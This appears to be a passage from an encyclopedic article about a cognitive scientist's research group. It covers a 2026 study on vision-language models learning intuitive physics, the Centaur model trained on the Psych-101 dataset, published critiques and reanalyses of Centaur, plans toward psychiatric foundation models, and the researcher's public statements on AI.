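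Further studies by his group were less encouraging. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two papers from 2025. In the first, models that handle images did poorly on such tasks and did not match human behaviour well. In the second, fine-tuning made them good at the task they had practised, but they did not seem to learn physical rules they could use elsewhere.

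The 2026 study directly tested whether interaction would help. A physics simulator produced pictures of towers of two to four coloured blocks, with one block out of place. Depending on the task, a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters had to judge whether the tower was stable or say how far to move the block. One group of models learned by trial and error, giving 16 answers for each picture and receiving a reward for each answer that depended on the resulting tower. The other group was shown correct answers. Each model was trained on 10,000 pictures and then tested on new ones.

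| Training task | Test task | Perfect score | Trial and error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | Same task | 1 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Move top block sideways | Same task | 20 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Move top block sideways | Judge stability | 1 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Move top block sideways | Move floor block sideways | 20 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Move floor block sideways and up | Same task | 20 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
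| Move floor block sideways and up | Move floor block sideways | 20 | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Both groups mastered the tasks they practised, but neither reliably transferred what it had learned. A model that could centre a block on top of a tower almost perfectly did badly when the block lay on the floor, although the only difference was that the block had further to go. Trial and error worked better when models went from moving the top block to judging stability, but with a larger model it worked worse. In the last row, the trial-and-error model often gave two numbers when the task required one, and it scored only 12.8 even when the researchers ignored its invalid answers.

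The models did at best slightly better than chance on photographs of real wooden towers. Those trained to judge stability by trial and error scored 0.60, and those trained on correct answers scored 0.59, both below the human average.

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues could also predict a tower's stability from the model's internal activity even before any training, so the model had the information but did not use it well. This is weaker evidence of physical knowledge than it may seem, because a few pixels across the middle of each picture were enough to tell whether a tower was stable. The result from an older model was more promising. After practising moving blocks, it learned to judge stability from fewer examples than an untrained copy needed.

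The experiment used a narrow form of interaction, in which the models made one move, received a score and went on to another picture without seeing the tower they had built. In an additional test, the researchers told a model about two moves and showed it the results before asking for a third. The model learned this task well too, but could not then solve the version with a single picture. A child playing with blocks makes long series of moves and sees what each one does. The study did not test whether a model would learn physics from that kind of experience, and its models were small by the standards of 2026. The results are therefore evidence against a quick benefit from trial and error, but they don't refute the 2023 conjecture.

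## The Munich institute, the Centaur model and Schulz's views on AI

The Institute for Human-Centered AI is part of Helmholtz Munich's Computational Health Center. Its researchers run psychological experiments on AI models, such as the block-tower study, and use AI models to study people. Schulz's Helmholtz Munich profile lists a 2026 article on how to measure what AI systems might do and a 2025 conference paper on interpreting the inner workings of neural networks.

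In his May 2024 interview with Helmholtz Munich, Schulz gave "the opportunity to work on things that actually matter" as one reason for joining. He also called the centre one of the best places for computational work, because it was building AI expertise along with its computing power. His medical goal was a foundation model for psychiatry, meaning a large model that learns from broad data and can serve many purposes. The model would search patient histories, genetic information and patterns of behaviour for signs of mental illness, and predict how individual patients would respond to different treatments.

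His profile still describes this as a longer-term goal. So far, the group has built Centaur. In the same interview, Schulz said his group was working on a model that should respond to any cognitive task "indistinguishably from human subjects".

### How Centaur works

Binz, Akata and colleagues first described the model in a 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, which is the source of the figures below. *Nature* published the final paper in July 2025, with Binz as first author and Schulz as last.

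The team began by turning experiments into text. They chose studies that had public records of every choice and could be put into writing without losing much. They wrote the text versions by hand, kept the instructions close to the originals and put each participant's whole session into one document. The dataset, Psych-101, has 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. It covers gambles, memory tests, bandit problems and many other tasks.

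In one of the bandit tasks, four options labelled L, G, O and U have payouts that drift over time. After the instructions, one participant's session begins "You press L and get 84.0 points", with double angle brackets around the L to mark it as a human choice. The next lines record 90 points for G, 53 for O and 24 for U. To predict the fifth choice, Centaur receives all the text up to that point and assigns each letter a probability. A good model would favour G, which this participant chose, earning 92 points.

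The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. They left its 70 billion parameters unchanged and added small "adapters" to its layers:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where X is what enters a layer, Y is what leaves it, W is the layer's original table of numbers, and α sets how much the addition counts. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which are much smaller than W. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million numbers. Centaur's adapters are eight numbers wide, so L₁ and L₂ would hold 64,000 each, or 0.2 per cent of W between them. Across the whole model, the adapters added 0.15 per cent.

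During training, the researchers scored Centaur only on how well it predicted the human choices, not the instructions or payouts. They went through the data once, because longer training made the model fit its training data too closely. This took about five days on a single graphics processor.

### How well it predicts people

The team trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by

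−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

where each p is the probability that the model had given to what the person actually did. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Guessing between two equally likely options scores 0.69, while giving the actual choice a probability of 90 per cent scores 0.11.

Centaur averaged 0.44, the score a model would get by always giving the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent. The original Llama averaged 0.58 (equivalent to 56 per cent), and a set of 14 specialized models from psychology and statistics averaged 0.56 (57 per cent).

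| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, average | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Bandit in which nearby options have similar rewards | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.76 |
| Horizon task | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Grammar judgement | 1.44 | 1.99 | 1.41 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

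The second row is the most relevant to Schulz's earlier work, because the specialized model there is Gaussian process regression with an uncertainty bonus. Centaur easily outperformed it, but the comparison put the older model at a disadvantage. The team fitted one set of its weights to all participants, whereas Schulz had fitted each person separately. They also left out people's tendency to choose tiles near their previous one, although including it had improved the model's predictions in his grid experiments. Centaur could infer both individual differences and this tendency from the earlier choices in the text.

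According to the paper's main text, Centaur came out ahead in all but one experiment, but the full results show it behind in two, the horizon task and grammar judgement. Centaur still behaved much like people when it played the horizon task by itself, with its own choices fed back into the text. It earned about as much as they did and used a similar amount of directed exploration, a behaviour GPT-3 had not shown.

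In another test, Centaur predicted moves in simple games. It was right 64 per cent of the time about human players and 35 per cent about an artificial player, which people also find harder to predict. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that the model must therefore have picked up on something important about human cognition.

The last three rows of the table show tests on experiments outside the training data. The first used the two-step task, the planning task that GPT-3 had also played, with a magic carpet in place of the spaceship. The test with three slot machines is less demanding than it seems, because Psych-101 already included bandit tasks with two options and with more than three. The specialized model did little better on this test than guessing, which would score 1.10, but its settings came from a task with two machines. In logical reasoning, Centaur did better than Llama but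 assigned a typical probability of only 19 per cent to the answers people gave.

### Does Centaur explain anything?

Schulz's Helmholtz Munich profile calls Centaur the first foundation model to "both predict and explain human behavior", but several groups of cognitive scientists dispute that it explains behavior.

The team's best evidence for it is a case study in which participants chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product as good or bad. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, to describe the participants' strategies. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur (181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better).

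The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted well and the rule had not. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. They therefore tried a mixture:

value = σ × (ratings weighted by expert) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings),

where the experts' weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. If σ is 0.5, B wins by 1.19 to 1. If σ is 0.8, A wins by 1 to 0.70. The mixture scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur, and a psychologist can read it as a statement about how people decide.

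Centaur was useful here because it showed that the first rule didn't account for something predictable, though the researchers had to work out what that was. They scored the mixture on the same participants whose choices had suggested it, so it still needs a test on new people.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that this kind of model cannot lead to a theory of the mind. A theory has to name mechanisms, which rule out some behaviour. For instance, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to retrieve over time, but researchers could train a model like Centaur on invented data in which they do. If Centaur's predictions failed, psychologists would not know whether to blame the data, the training method or some of its 70 billion parameters.

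This is a convincing criticism of the method, which could fit many kinds of behaviour, but the finished model is more restricted, as its poor predictions of the artificial player show. Binz and his co-authors also wrote that the next step was to turn Centaur into a unified theory, and Orr and colleagues acknowledge that the *Nature* version made more modest claims than the preprint. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether Centaur can be turned into such a theory.

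Orr and colleagues also raise two points that researchers could test. The Centaur team did not compare its model with models built on Soar or ACT-R, two long-established attempts to describe the whole mind as a computer program. It also did not give people the written versions of the experiments, so nobody knows whether people behave the same way when they read about coloured shapes as when they see them.

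Bowers, Puebla and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that the model lacks even basic human limits. In their tests, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could be made to "respond" within a millisecond, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a July 2025 news article in *Science*.

The digit result arises because Centaur still has the digits in its text, whereas people have to remember them. Psych-101 includes a digit task with 472 participants, and Centaur predicted their answers much better than the specialized model did, by 0.55 to 0.94. It can therefore reproduce human errors on lists of ordinary length without having a human memory. This is a practical as well as a theoretical problem, because Binz and his co-authors propose using Centaur to try out new experiments before running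 them on people.

The Centaur team does not appear to have published a direct reply to either paper. Live Science asked them about a later criticism, that the model had memorized patterns, but had received no answer when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking*. In the team's later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), Centaur predicted behaviour better in tasks that were not in its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is evidence against pure memorization, but it does not answer the objection about memory limits.

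Both groups of critics praise Psych-101, and other researchers have started to use it. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), for example, compares models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the data.

### The LAPITHS reanalysis

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues tested whether ordinary language models could match Centaur without training on human choices. They gave five models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, a file about rewards in the two-step task. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51.

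The researchers caution that the scores are not strictly comparable, because they estimated probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times, while Centaur's come directly from the model. A bigger problem is that the file contained reward information for the current trial, which players learn only after choosing. When the researchers removed it, the two models they report scored 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing, so the experiment does not show that untrained models can do what Centaur does.

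Da Pelo and colleagues also gave Centaur 0.42 out of 1 for cognitive plausibility. Half of this score depends on whether a model has the mechanisms that psychologists attribute to people, such as limited memory and planning with knowledge of the routes. They marked Centaur down on planning because its design has no explicit planning component. But a neural network can perform a calculation without a separate component for it, and they did not look inside the model for planning.

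Their objection about response times is stronger. The Centaur team found that people took longer over choices the model was less certain about, and presented this as a success beyond predicting choices. But people generally take longer over uncertain choices, so a model that predicts choices well should also predict some of the delay.

The same problem affects the evidence from brain scans. Centaur's internal activity predicted the brain activity of 94 people in the two-step task better than Llama's did. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the one participants used to answer. The team noted that this may simply reflect how well Centaur predicts choices.

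### From people in general to individual patients

A psychiatric model would have to predict the behavior of individuals, but Psych-101 contains little information about its participants. Its successor, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. It also includes their age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses where available.

In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues added these details to the text as a short interview before each experiment. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations and was negligible even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. Just telling an existing model about a patient's diagnosis is therefore unlikely to be enough for psychiatry. Training a model on such details might work better, but the study did not test that.

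The same study found that the training that turns language models into helpful assistants makes them worse at predicting human behaviour. In the Qwen family, the decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The researchers hope that models will one day simulate patients so that psychiatrists can practise on difficult cases, but these results suggest that an ordinary chatbot would be a poor starting point.

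A person's behaviour may be more informative than a description of them. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people who each did several tasks. They trained a model to predict someone's choices in one task from their choices in another, and it outperformed Centaur on new participants.

Schulz's institute also has smaller psychiatric projects. Kristin Witte, a doctoral researcher he supervises, has studied how decision-making relates to anxiety and depression. In July 2025 she presented a proof-of-concept study of open language models in talking therapy. She is also building models that give feedback on psychotherapy, and testing how chatbots respond when users discuss psychiatric problems over a long period. As she describes them, none of these projects predicts which treatment will help a patient.

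### Public statements on AI

Schulz made his fullest public comments on AI in the May 2024 interview. He said that researchers did not understand much about how language models "tick", even though the models would soon be part of many areas of life. He wanted to understand them better and help make them "beneficial for everyone". He thought psychological experiments were needed because looking at a model's internal numbers was not enough. He said his biggest challenge was convincing people that machine psychology was a serious field.

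He also said that machines, unlike people, lacked a "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to oneself and others) and often responded without planning ahead. He was describing the models of early 2024, and his group's own results complicate both claims. GPT-3 had already shown signs of planning, and GPT-4 could make some use of another player's perspective when prompted, though this doesn't settle whether a model understands other minds. Developers have since trained many models to reason step by step before they answer, so his remark about planning applies less now.

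In January 2025, Schulz led one of four groups of scientists in a published debate, *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025). Emily Bender, Marco Marelli and Matthew Botvinick led the others. In Helmholtz Munich's *AI in Science*, Binz said he expected researchers to spend less time gathering information and more time checking it, and he wanted universities to build their own open models instead of relying on large companies.

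When Centaur appeared in *Nature* that July, Schulz said in Helmholtz Munich's press release *AI That Thinks Like Us* (2025), "We're just getting started and already seeing enormous potential." In the same release, Binz called for transparent and controllable systems and recommended open models that institutions run on their own computers. Schulz does not comment on AI regulation, open models or catastrophic risks from AI in either the release or the 2024 interview.
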